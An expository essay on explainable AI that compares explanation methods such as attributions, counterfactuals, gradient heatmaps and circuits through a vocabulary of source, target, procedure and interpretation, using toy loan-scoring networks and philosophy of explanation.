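# Comparing AI explanation methods through a common vocabulary of source, target, procedure and causal status

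## What makes explanation methods hard to compare

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. Explanation methods are procedures that take information about a model and produce something meant to help a person understand it. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a single scheme for describing these methods, gives the examples of a loan applicant rejected by an automated credit-scoring system and a patient for whom a clinical model predicts a high risk of disease. Both want to know why the system decided as it did, whether the decision was fair, and what they could change. Many methods offer some kind of answer, but they start from different evidence and address different questions, so it is often unclear whether one method is better than another or just does something different.

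### What a trained model computes

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input (such as an applicant's income and debts, the brightness of each pixel in an image, or numerical codes for the words of a sentence) and returns a prediction, which is also a number or a list of numbers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The trained model then uses the same weights for every input. In a neural network, the calculation passes through layers of simple units, and the intermediate values of these units, called activations, change with the input.

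Suppose a bank uses an absurdly small network with a single intermediate unit *h*:

*h* = max(0, 2 × income − debt)
score = 0.5 × *h* − 2

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank approves any application that scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 produces an activation of 2 and a score of −1, so the bank refuses the loan. The constants 2, −1, 0.5 and −2 are the weights. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of the numbers used to calculate it changes slightly. For this applicant, it is 1 for income and −0.5 for debt. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt at a common framework for explanation methods, treats weights and gradients as undisputed facts about a model, bugs aside. But a real network has millions or billions of weights, and a person who looks at them learns almost nothing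 about why the network made a given prediction.

### The main families of method

Explanation methods turn such facts into something a person can use, and they fall roughly into families.

- Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in a prediction.
- A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short weighted sum, that imitates the original closely enough for people to study it instead.
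- A counterfactual is an altered input, usually close to the real one, for which the model gives a different prediction.
- Concept methods estimate how far an idea that people already have a word for, such as "striped", figures in the model's activations or predictions.
- Prototype methods point to typical examples and present the prediction as a matter of resemblance to them.
- A circuit is a set of internal components that together carry out one recognisable piece of the model's behaviour.
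- Generated text puts a reason into ordinary sentences, which the model itself or a second model writes.

Categories of explanation methods overlap. For example, LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, fit a linear surrogate and then report its weights as feature attributions. Zhong's list also includes rule-based models, argumentation, and hybrids that use attributions to guide the search for a counterfactual.

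### Three outputs without a common unit

For the rejected applicant, one reasonable attribution is +3 points of score for income and −2 points for debt. An applicant with no income and no debt would score −2, so adding these contributions gives the rejected applicant's actual score of −1.

A second output comes from *MDNet* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a network that takes a microscope image of bladder tissue and writes a short diagnostic report. For every word, the network also computes a separate 14 by 14 grid of attention weights over the image, which a doctor can view as a heatmap. The 196 weights are positive and add up to one, so each gives one location's share of the total weight in the image summary that the network used to produce that word.

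The third explanation describes the roles of a model's components instead of giving numbers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out who receives something in a sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model gets about 80 per cent of such sentences right. Wang and colleagues' explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), some heads detect that a name occurs twice and pass on the position of the repeat. Four "S-inhibition" heads use this to steer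 later heads away from the repeated name. Three "name mover" heads, now directed at Mary, output her name, while two "negative name mover" heads push the other way and lower the model's confidence.

An attribution of +3 cannot be ranked against an attention weight of 0.04, and neither number can be converted into attention heads. Three separate problems make such results hard to compare.

Explanation methods are hard to compare partly because they work on different kinds of data. A debt figure means something by itself, but a pixel needs the rest of the image and a word depends on its neighbours. Many methods remove a feature to see how the prediction changes, and how they remove it depends on the data. They might enter an average value in a table, grey out a patch of an image, or delete a word, perhaps leaving a sentence that no one would write. The methods also have access to different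 parts of the model. Palacio and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP use only inputs and predictions, while the MDNet heatmaps come from the network's internal activations.

Explanation methods can produce different kinds of output even from identical data. For the same loan applicant, a counterfactual method could show that the bank would have approved the loan with an income of 4 instead of 3, or with a debt of 2 instead of 4. Someone who saw only the attribution of +3 for income might conclude that income was not the problem, although one more unit would have been enough for approval. The two results are consistent because the attribution measures the distance from an applicant who has nothing, while the counterfactual measures the distance from the approval line.

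Explanation methods also serve different goals, so they are tested in different ways. The applicant wants to know what to change, the pathologist wants to check that a word in the report is based on the right piece of tissue, and the researcher wants to know the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues asked a pathologist to draw the regions that matter for the diagnosis on some test images, and found a fairly strong match with a related heatmap that the network computes for the diagnosis as a whole. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit on faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which roughly measure whether the circuit behaves like the full model, omits anything that matters, and includes anything that doesn't. A heatmap could match the pathologist's drawing perfectly but fail a test of faithfulness because the diagnosis depended on something else in the image, and a circuit could pass all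 three of its tests but be useless to a doctor.

### Incommensurable, incomparable, or merely in disagreement

Incommensurability means the lack of a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the term to Euclid and to magnitudes such as the side and diagonal of a square. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. If one fitted *q* times into the side and *p* times into the diagonal, Pythagoras' theorem would require *p*² = 2*q*². This is impossible for positive whole numbers, because *p*² contains the factor 2 an even number of times and 2*q*² contains it an odd number of times. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is longer than the side.

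Incommensurable things can still be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007, revised 2021) recommends calling two things "incommensurable" when no scale measures *how much* better or greater one is than the other. They are incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them, such as better, worse or equally good. Incomparable things are always incommensurable. A comparison must also be made in some respect. One career may be better than another for financial security but incomparable with it for sense of purpose. If the respect does not apply to the things in question, the entry calls them noncomparable, as with the number four and the colour blue with respect to their tastiness.

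The loan attribution and the loan counterfactual are incommensurable, because there is no rate for converting three points of score into a two-unit cut in debt. The counterfactual is still better with respect to telling the applicant what to change, because it names a change that would have been enough. The bladder heatmap and the GPT-2 circuit are noncomparable with respect to locating a tumour, because the circuit has nothing to do with images. Whether two methods can be compared therefore depends on the respect in which they are being compared.

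Philosophers use the term "incommensurability" in different ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, finds that it covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, as revised in June 2025, applies the word only to the stronger case, in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good. The weaker, geometrical sense is more useful for explanation methods because it still allows some comparisons.

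Two results disagree only if they share a common measure. If two people measure the same diagonal and get different lengths, at least one of them is wrong. The same is true if two programs compute the share of debt in one prediction, using the same definition of "share", and return −2 and −1.5. Attribution methods often return different numbers for the same prediction, but they disagree only if they define the share in the same way.

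Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, made "incommensurable" famous in 1962 by using it in yet another sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that successive scientific traditions lack a common measure because they use different concepts and methods to address different problems. For example, "planet" included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and Copernicus reversed this. Kuhn repeatedly denied that this made theories incomparable, and astronomers can check both systems' predictions of planetary positions against the same observations. Explanation methods are not rival theories of this sort. Their developers share the same mathematics, including the definition of a gradient, and a bank could give an applicant both an attribution and a counterfactual without contradicting itself. But one part of Kuhn's account does fit XAI rather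 well, since authors use the same words for different things.

### Conflicting uses of "explanation"

Palacio and colleagues collected definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from twelve works. Josephson and Josephson (1996) define an explanation as an "assignment of causal responsibility". Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, define it as an interpretable approximation of the original model. Montavon and colleagues (2018) define it as the collection of features that contributed to a decision in a given example. In the loan example, these definitions refer to different things. The list "income +3, debt −2" is an explanation in Montavon's sense. In Lundberg and Lee's sense, the explanation is the simple model the list comes from. Under the 1996 definition, there is no explanation until someone has shown that income and debt caused the score.

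Two other definitions in the collection use almost the same words for different terms. Dam and colleagues define *explanation* as a measure of how far a human observer can understand the reasons behind a decision. Biran and Cotton define *interpretation* this way, but with "cause" in place of "reasons".

The twelve works show that two papers can both report on the quality of "explanations" while measuring different things. They cannot show how common this confusion is, because its critics selected them, and some of the twelve agree with one another. Five years later, Zhong still finds three positions in the literature: that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, that explainable models are interpretable but not always the reverse, and that the two words mean the same thing. Zhong's review is also selective, and Zhong does not say how many authors hold each view.

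The confusion extends to the ethics guidelines, laws and technical standards that apply to companies, which *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) compares. The OECD covers transparency and explainability in a single principle, which includes everything from telling people they are dealing with an AI system to giving them the factors behind a result. The European Commission's expert group treats explainability as one of three parts of transparency, along with traceability and communication. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for information about "the logic involved". By 2023, legal scholars had read this phrase both as an explanation of the individual decision and as a general account of the features the system uses. A bank that gave its applicant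 the two loan attributions would satisfy the first reading but probably not the second.

Palacio and colleagues illustrate the problem of loose definitions with research on adversarial examples. These are inputs, typically images, with changes too small for a person to notice that make a model give an arbitrary prediction. After their discovery in 2013, many groups proposed defences. But researchers had no agreed definition of an adversarial input, and each group could choose its own threat model, meaning its assumptions about what the attacker can see and do. A defence that works against an attacker who sees only predictions may fail against one who has the weights and gradients, so success rates from two such tests cannot be used to rank the defences. Other researchers soon showed that many of the proposed defences were ineffective, and researchers in the field began to insist on explicit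 threat models and a stated limit for what counts as a "small" change.

The parallel supports stating terms first, and Palacio and colleagues propose separate definitions of explanation and interpretation for that purpose. The parallel is a weaker guide to what those definitions will achieve. Once a threat model is specified, anyone can run the attack and see whether a defence keeps the prediction unchanged. Explanation methods have no single outcome of that kind to measure, and even with the terms fixed, the applicant, the pathologist and the researcher would still be looking for different things.

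## Explanation, explanandum, explanans and interpretation

Palacio and colleagues first ask whether an explanation is an action, a process, an outcome or an object. They consulted six general reference works, including Merriam-Webster, Oxford and Wikipedia, and concluded that most treat an explanation as a statement. A statement is about something that already exists, which they call the explanandum, Latin for "what is to be explained" (plural *explananda*). The explanation is the process of describing the explanandum, and the resulting description is the explanans, "what explains" (plural *explanantia*). A separate word for the output is useful because ordinary English uses "explanation" for both the act of explaining and the resulting sentence.

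They then require the explanandum to be "factual and axiomatic", meaning that people can accept it without further argument, because the definition would be circular if the thing described needed an explanation itself. Besides a network's weights, they accept the equations that connect its units, the loss for a particular input (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) and the gradient of that loss. This gives a first definition: "An explanation is the process of describing one or more facts."

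On that definition, a printout of a million weights would be an explanation. Palacio and colleagues therefore add the purpose of making something understandable, which they again take from the dictionaries. In their revised definition, the process must describe facts in a way that helps a person understand "aspects related to said facts". With a gradient, for example, a person might learn where in the image it is large, or how it is connected to something else, such as a feature that matters for the prediction.

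Palacio and colleagues define interpretation as the assignment of meaning to an explanation. They follow Wikipedia's entry, which describes a philosophical interpretation as an assignment of meanings to concepts, symbols or objects. Most of the reference works define interpretation in terms of "explanation", which would again be circular. Palacio and colleagues apply the word both to simple conventions, such as whether red or blue marks the high values on a heatmap, and to claims about the model. In their example, a network recognises a chicken, and high scores for the beak's pixels are interpreted to mean that the network has correctly detected the beak and connects it with the class "chicken".

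These are very different kinds of meaning. A colour key holds because author and reader agree on it, and another key would work just as well. Whether the network detected the beak is a question of fact, so agreement can't settle it. Palacio and colleagues allow people to contest an interpretation, but they also write that interpretations are valid as long as their statements cohere. That is true of a colour key, but coherence is much too weak a test for the claim about the beak.

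### The two requirements and the three questions

Palacio and colleagues want their definitions to support a framework for every explanation method, and they set two requirements for it. The framework must be *commensurable*, because comparing two methods fairly requires common measures, and these require a common vocabulary and prior agreement on what counts as an explanation and what counts as an interpretation. The vocabulary is at most a precondition for these measures. The framework must also be *universal*, meaning that a single workflow must identify the basic facts and the operations on them for any method, and people can compare these as long as the context stays the same.

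The workflow consists of three questions that anyone who proposes a method should answer.

- *What* does the method take in, and what does it put out? These are its source and target. Mathematicians do something similar when they write *f*: *X* → *Y* before they say what *f* does.
- *How* does the method get from source to target? This is its procedure. Palacio and colleagues leave out the question of how the model itself reaches a prediction, because explanation methods are supposed to find that out.
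- *Why* concerns the interpretation. If the meaning assigned to the output is causal, the causal link supplies the "why". If the output shows only a correlation, the method has no "why", which they accept. Someone who discovers that a model is unfair can stop using it without knowing the cause.

Palacio and colleagues cite Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) for the idea that explanations answer these three kinds of question. But Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, asks what happened in an event, how it happened and why it happened. Each question requires more demanding reasoning than the one before, from inferring unobserved events, to simulating a change, to imagining alternative causes. Miller's why-question about a refused loan is why the bank refused it, whereas the corresponding question for Palacio and colleagues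 is whether a given method's output may be read causally. A method's developer could answer all three of Palacio and colleagues' questions without telling the applicant anything about the refusal.

### One heatmap in these terms

The gradient heatmap is one of the oldest ways to explain an image classifier, and Palacio and colleagues use a version of it as an example. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network gives each class a score. If the score for "cat" were a simple weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would show how important that pixel is for "cat". The score of a real network is far more complicated, but close to one particular image *I*₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

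*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* is the gradient of *S* at *I*₀

The procedure uses a single backward pass through the network to compute the rate at which the "cat" score changes with each colour value in the image. Every pixel has three such rates, for red, green and blue, and the method keeps the largest absolute value. A pixel with rates of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7. The method then arranges these values in the shape of the image and displays them as brightness.

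In the vocabulary of Palacio and colleagues, the gradient is the explanandum, reducing it to one number per pixel and arranging those numbers in a grid is the explanation, and the heatmap is the explanans. The *what* is the step from a gradient to a grid of non-negative numbers, and the *how* is the procedure just described. The *why* depends on the interpretation, and people have given this kind of map at least three different meanings.

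The most modest reading is sensitivity, meaning that a tiny change to a bright pixel would alter the score more than the same change to a dark one. This follows from the definition of a gradient. Simonyan and colleagues go further and expect the bright pixels to correspond to the location of the object. That is a prediction about photographs and networks, and it could be wrong. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which treats the same gradients as sensitivity maps, describes their match with regions a person would find meaningful as "rough at best". The third reading is that bright pixels show where the network is attending. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), defines a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction, "i.e., a pixel the ..." Nothing in the calculation corresponds to looking, and the passage gives no test that could show the network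 was looking elsewhere.

Separating the explanans from its interpretation helps here because people who disagree about what the heatmap shows can still agree on every number in it. Palacio and colleagues complained in 2021 that most XAI work develops methods and neglects interpretation. The textbook's "i.e." is a recent example of this neglect.

The definitions are less clear about where a method begins. Palacio and colleagues list gradients both among the facts that an explanation can take as input and among the low-level quantities that it should ideally output. So one person could describe the gradient as the source of the heatmap, while another could describe the image and the weights as the source and treat calculating the gradient as part of the procedure. Both would be following the definitions, but a comparison of two methods could be misleading if their descriptions started at different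 points.

### Two uses of "explanandum" and "explanans"

Philosophers had used both Latin words for decades before XAI adopted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defined the explanandum in 1948 as a sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans as the sentences that account for it. In one of their examples, the explanandum is that an oar partly under water looks bent, and the explanans includes the law of refraction. Miller follows the same usage. He imagines a person asking why a system that classifies pictures of arthropods labelled one a spider instead of a beetle. The explanandum is the label, and the explanans is that the animal has eight legs.

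Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, apply this usage to machine learning. They think much of the confusion in XAI arises because it is unclear what a method is meant to explain. The explanandum could be the model's prediction, the real-world quantity it predicts, or some element inside the model. The explanans could be the model's inputs, the real-world variables behind those inputs, some of the training data, or an element inside the model. An explanation also needs a link between the two. The link can be a mere association, but people usually want a causal one, in which the explanans makes a difference to the explanandum.

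Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cat and the heatmap is brightest around the ears. The two usages apply to this case as follows.

| Term | As the input and output of a method | As a phenomenon and what accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | The gradient of the "cat" score | The prediction "cat" |
| Explanans | The heatmap | The pixels around the ears |
| What joins them | The steps that turn the gradient into a heatmap | An explanatory link, for example that different pixels there would have changed the prediction |

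The two columns differ in every entry. In the right-hand column, the gradient is evidence for the link between the explanandum and the explanans, rather than either of them, and the heatmap displays that evidence. Palacio and colleagues conflate the evidence a method uses with the thing it explains. People who ask for an explanation of a cat prediction want to understand the prediction, and most of them have never heard of the gradient.

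The merger makes it harder to tell whether two explanations answer the same question. LIME reads inputs and predictions, and the heatmap method reads gradients, so they have different explananda on Palacio and colleagues' definition. Yet a person might use both to find out why the network predicted "cat". One gradient can also serve several inquiries, including why the network chose this class and where in the photograph the animal is. If the only word for the thing explained refers to the gradient, these inquiries appear to have the same explanandum.

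The framework includes the phenomenon through the "aspects related to said facts" in its definition of explanation, and through interpretation, which is supposed to connect the output with something people care about, such as whether the network relies on the right part of the picture. But the phenomenon enters only at the end, so it cannot guide the choice of source and procedure.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, shares two authors with the *XAI Handbook* and states that it keeps the Handbook's terminology. But it returns to the older meaning of "explanandum", which it defines as "What is to be explained, i.e. a model and its prediction." In its example, the explanandum is a network's classification of an image and the explanans is a heatmap. The explanans is still the output of a method, but the explanandum is now what puzzles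 someone. It is simplest to call the gradient the source and keep "explanandum" for the prediction.

### Does the definition guarantee fidelity?

Palacio and colleagues claim that their framework meets several standards that others have set for explanations. One is fidelity, which they take from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). That paper's networks first translate an input into a few concepts, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, and then score each concept's relevance to the prediction. Fidelity requires the concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input. Concepts can do this to different degrees, and the networks have to be trained for it. Part of the network rebuilds the input from the concepts, and training penalises the errors.

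Palacio and colleagues transfer the requirement from concepts to explanations and write that their definition guarantees that explanations meet it. They argue that a method's output preserves the relevant information because the facts the method takes in are true and a well-defined function turns them into the output.

The premises are mostly acceptable, since a published method usually specifies its steps, but the word "relevant" appears in the conclusion and in neither premise. A function that turns every gradient into a black square is well defined, as is one that returns the original photograph unchanged. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (2020) uses the unchanged input as its example of a trivial explanation, which is easy to understand but lacks fidelity because it reveals nothing about the model's behaviour.

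Better examples come from methods that people actually use. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same quantity to every score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the quantity depends on the image. Imagine two networks that look at just two pixels, *a* and *b*:

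Network 1: cat = 3*a*, dog = *a*
Network 2: cat = 3*a* + 10*b*, dog = *a* + 10*b*

The cat score exceeds the dog score by 2*a* in both networks. If *a* is 1, both give "cat" a probability of about 88 per cent, whatever the value of *b*. The gradient of the cat score with respect to *a* is 3 in both networks, but with respect to *b* it is 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The second heatmap is therefore brightest at *b*, a pixel that has no effect on the prediction, even though its values are correct and the procedure is well defined.

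This trick does not affect the gradient of the loss, which Palacio and colleagues use in their example. The loss depends on the probabilities, so its gradient at *b* is zero in both networks. But Srinivas and Fleuret report that loss gradients can also differ considerably between models with similar losses.

Ordinary training does not deliberately add a term like 10*b*, and the heatmaps of ordinary networks tend to look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the scores can also be read mathematically as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained networks so that this model matched real images more closely, the gradient maps became more structured and explanatory, and a worse match had the opposite effect. They conjecture that standard training produces some of this match by accident, which would explain the orderly heatmaps. If they are right, a tidy map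 of a cat may get its shape from what cat pictures look like and reveal less about how the network tells cats from dogs.

The way an image is encoded can also change a map while the predictions stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that give identical answers, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The gradient is the same in both networks, but some attribution methods multiply it by the pixel value. If the gradient is 3, a pixel with value 0.8 in the first network gets an attribution of 2.4, and the same pixel, with value −0.2 in the second, gets −0.6. Both attributions are calculated correctly from true facts, but they give opposite answers to someone who wants to know whether the pixel counted for or against the prediction.

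This problem is familiar from the philosophy of scientific explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of table salt that a witch has hexed by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can correctly deduce that a particular hexed sample will dissolve. But the hex doesn't explain why the sample dissolves, because salt dissolves without it. Wesley Salmon, who developed a theory of explanation to handle such cases, wrote that irrelevancies are harmless in arguments "but fatal in explanations". Most theories of explanation also allow that some accurate claims only describe, such as a guidebook's account of what a bird looks like. This distinction is harder to make if explanation is defined as description.

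Freiesleben and König in effect offer a partial defence. They deny that methods such as SHAP and LIME are "wrong" when somebody builds a model that tricks them. An explanation has to be simple, so it cannot be faithful to every aspect of a complex model, and each method is correct about the aspect it describes. This is reasonable, but it also limits what Palacio and colleagues can claim. The definition guarantees that the heatmap is true to the gradient. That sounds like fidelity to the thing explained if the gradient is the explanandum, but the guarantee no longer holds when the explanandum is the prediction.

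Palacio and colleagues themselves warn that specially built networks can fool LIME and SHAP, even though both methods start from true inputs and predictions and follow specified steps. They also discuss a separate criterion, faithfulness, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test by removing features and checking whether the resulting drop in the predicted probability matches the relevance scores. An explanation can fail this test. Without such a test, a person who sees a bright patch on the background can't tell whether the network relies on the background or the method has produced a misleading map.

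### Is an output that only machines read an explanation?

The revised definition requires a human consumer. Palacio and colleagues argue that explanations exist to enable understanding, which "can be thought of as being unique to humans", so output used only by machines does not explain anything and belongs to a verification system.

The first premise comes from dictionaries, and theories of explanation differ on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts Hempel's theory, which is about logical form, and Salmon's, which requires real processes, with theories based on how people actually explain things. An audience is essential if explaining is something people do for one another, but a deduction can be valid even if nobody reads it. Palacio and colleagues assume the second premise without argument, which is harmless if they are only deciding how to use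 a word.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because machines can use an explanation for something other than verification. Simonyan and colleagues used their heatmaps to locate objects in photographs, not to verify anything about the network. They fed each heatmap to a program that separates an object from its background by colour. The program estimated the object's colours from the brightest 5 per cent of the pixels and the background's colours from the darkest 30 per cent. In a 2013 object-location competition, this approach had an error rate of 46.4 per cent with five guesses per image, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose system had learned from labelled locations.

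Verification does describe some other cases. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, the explanations are images used to train a new classifier. If it becomes more accurate than an identical classifier trained on plain reconstructions of the same pictures, this suggests that the explanations contain information useful for the task. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with tests that need no human participants, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. But these tests evaluate explanations that people will later read, and it would be odd to deny that a heatmap is an explanation just because nobody reads it during the test.

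Defining an explanation partly by its effect on a reader creates a difficulty, because a heatmap that confuses one doctor and helps another would be an explanation only for the second. Freiesleben and König separate the question of what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon, which researchers can address with conceptual analysis and mathematics, from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person, which requires studies with people. On their approach, a researcher could establish that the ear pixels account for the prediction "cat" before finding out whether anyone understands the heatmap that shows it.

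## What a method reads and what it produces

An explanation method works like a function *e*: *S* → *T*, where the source domain *S* contains everything the method could read and the target domain *T* everything it could produce. Palacio and colleagues point out that the model limits the source, because a method can only read what the model contains or does. The target is almost unlimited, but in practice it has to be something people can understand. They give the tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, as an example of something nobody can picture.

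Because this notation treats a method as a function of its source, the method must give the same explanation for any two models that match in everything the source contains, however much they differ elsewhere. One can therefore find out what a source leaves out by looking for different models that match in this way. Methods that sample at random may return different results on different runs, but only because the random numbers differ.

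### What each source reveals and hides

The bank's one-unit network is small enough to try this on. It computes *h* = max(0, 2 × income − debt) and a score of 0.5 × *h* − 2. The refused applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 4 and a score of −1.

A single input with its prediction is the least informative source. The applicant's figures and the score of −1 are consistent with the bank's network, but also with a model that gives everybody −1. An account based only on this source can at most give a good reason for refusing someone with these figures. Freiesleben and König call that a justification and reserve "explanation" for the actual reasons behind a decision.

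Querying many predictions gives far more information. Varying the debt while the income stays at 3 would show that the score reaches 0 at a debt of 2 and stays at −2 from a debt of 6 upwards. Enough queries could map how the score depends on income and debt, but they would not show how the network calculates it. Suppose a second bank's network has two identical copies of *h*, each with a weight of 0.25. Both networks return the same score for every applicant, so no number of queries can distinguish them.

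The gradient with respect to the input covers all features at once and takes little compute. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that gradient methods need only one or a few passes through the network, whereas methods that change features need a number of queries that grows at least linearly with the number of features. But the gradient does not show the effect of larger changes. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 5, 2 × income − debt is −1, so *h* is 0 and the gradient is 0 for both features. Neither feature seems to matter, although an income of 4.5 would have been enough for approval.

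Researchers often look for information inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can show that a network encodes a property without showing that the network uses it. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe had some success predicting the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations probably still carry information about the words it receives. The bank's network could contain a unit that copies the applicant's age and has a weight of 0 in the score. A probe could read the age perfectly from that unit's activation, and it would give the same result if the weight were 0.3 and age affected every decision.

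A trained network's weights, together with the equations that connect its units, determine every prediction, gradient and activation, so in principle they describe its calculation completely. But they do not show which data produced them, since two banks could arrive at the same weights from different records, one set full of clerical errors.

Some methods explain a prediction through the model's training examples. The most direct is leave-one-out, in which researchers remove one example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. In a loan model, this can expose a mislabelled record, but it does not show what the model does with an applicant's figures. It also misses interactions between records. If two are nearly identical, removing either one changes little because the other remains. Attribution is harder if a bank retrains its model every month on the loans it has granted,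 because one record can then affect which records come later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that a method for such cases is fully specified only when its developers state what they alter, what happens to the later data, and which result they measure. It finds that most disagreements in this literature concern these choices and have little to do with the quality of the estimates.

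Coarser descriptions of the source can hide such differences. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by whether their information comes from the learned model, from domain knowledge or from the participation of users. LIME and Grad-CAM both fall into the first group, although LIME needs only the model's predictions and Grad-CAM makes heatmaps from its gradients and activations. The grouping is still useful because it includes sources outside the model. A doctor's knowledge, for example, may make an explanation more sensible to other doctors without making it describe the model more accurately.

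### Attribution to features, training examples and components

Three research communities have developed attribution methods largely in isolation. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores parts of the network, such as neurons or attention heads. Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that all three use a function that assigns scores to possible influences on a prediction. They differ in what they score, but they share three techniques: changing something and measuring the effect, calculating gradients, and fitting a linear approximation.

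In the loan network, the effect of an input, an internal value or a training record can be calculated the same way, by subtracting the score after a change from the original score. If the applicant's debt is 0 instead of 4, the score rises from −1 to 1, so the debt accounts for −2. If *h* is 0 instead of 2, the score falls to −2, so *h* accounts for +1. If the bank removes one training record and retrains, the score might fall to −1.1, so the record accounts for +0.1.

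The same happens with more elaborate techniques. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of adding an item over all possible subsets of the other items. SHAP applies it to features, Data Shapley to training examples and Neuron Shapley to neurons. Likewise, LIME fits a linear model to the presence or absence of features, Datamodels does so for training examples, and COAR for components. Zhang, Han and colleagues suggest looking for techniques that one community uses and another lacks. For example, they list no component method that uses second-order gradients, which are common in data attribution.

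They conclude that the three types differ mainly in perspective. This is convincing as a claim about procedures, but the scores are not interchangeable. The effects of −2, +1 and +0.1 are all in points of score, but nobody should add them up or rank them together. The +1 for *h* combines the contributions of income (+3) and debt (−2), so a list with all three would count the same influence twice. The training record acts earlier, through the weights, and may have affected how the network treats every applicant.

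Methods that share a technique may also share its weaknesses. A training example or component that has a duplicate can look unimportant when a method removes only one copy at a time. Different kinds of attribution also complement each other. Zhang, Han and colleagues describe a case in which feature attribution may give no sign that a model relies on sensitive features, while component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns. These neurons would be a reason to look further, but they would show that the model relies on the bias only if changing them also changed the predictions.

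### The source is not the thing explained

Like the gradient of the "cat" score, other sources can be used to answer several questions. An auditor with data on 10,000 loan applicants and the model's predictions for them could study a single prediction (why the bank refused one applicant), the model's overall behaviour (how it treats debt), or the phenomenon the data record (why people fail to repay loans).

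Zhong notes that LIME is typically local, meaning that it explains one prediction, but that local attributions from a whole dataset can support a global analysis. That analysis depends on how the attributions are combined, because averaging can hide a feature's influence. If a feature counts +2 for half of the applicants and −2 for the other half, its average is 0, although it affects every decision.

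To draw conclusions about borrowers rather than about the model, the auditor needs evidence that the table doesn't contain. The model's predictions of who will default are informative about borrowers only as far as they are accurate. To check their accuracy, the auditor would at least need to know who actually repaid.

The object of explanation also determines which queries make sense. Many methods query the model on artificial inputs, such as an applicant with no income and a debt of 15, even if nobody like that appears in the training data. Freiesleben and König point out that models extrapolate badly, and that two models fitted to the same data with similar accuracy can disagree on such inputs. Some researchers call explanations that use these queries "true to the model" and those that avoid them "true to the data". A developer looking for bugs may well want to know what the model does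 with such applicants. Freiesleben and König think that most other people want to know how the model behaves on inputs where it can predict reliably. That seems right for the refused applicant, and even more so for someone studying why people default.

### Is reading inputs and outputs enough?

Palacio and colleagues believe that access to a model's internals provides much more direct evidence of how it reaches a decision. They conclude that "it is not enough to rely only on the input domain" as a source, because specially built networks can fool LIME and SHAP.

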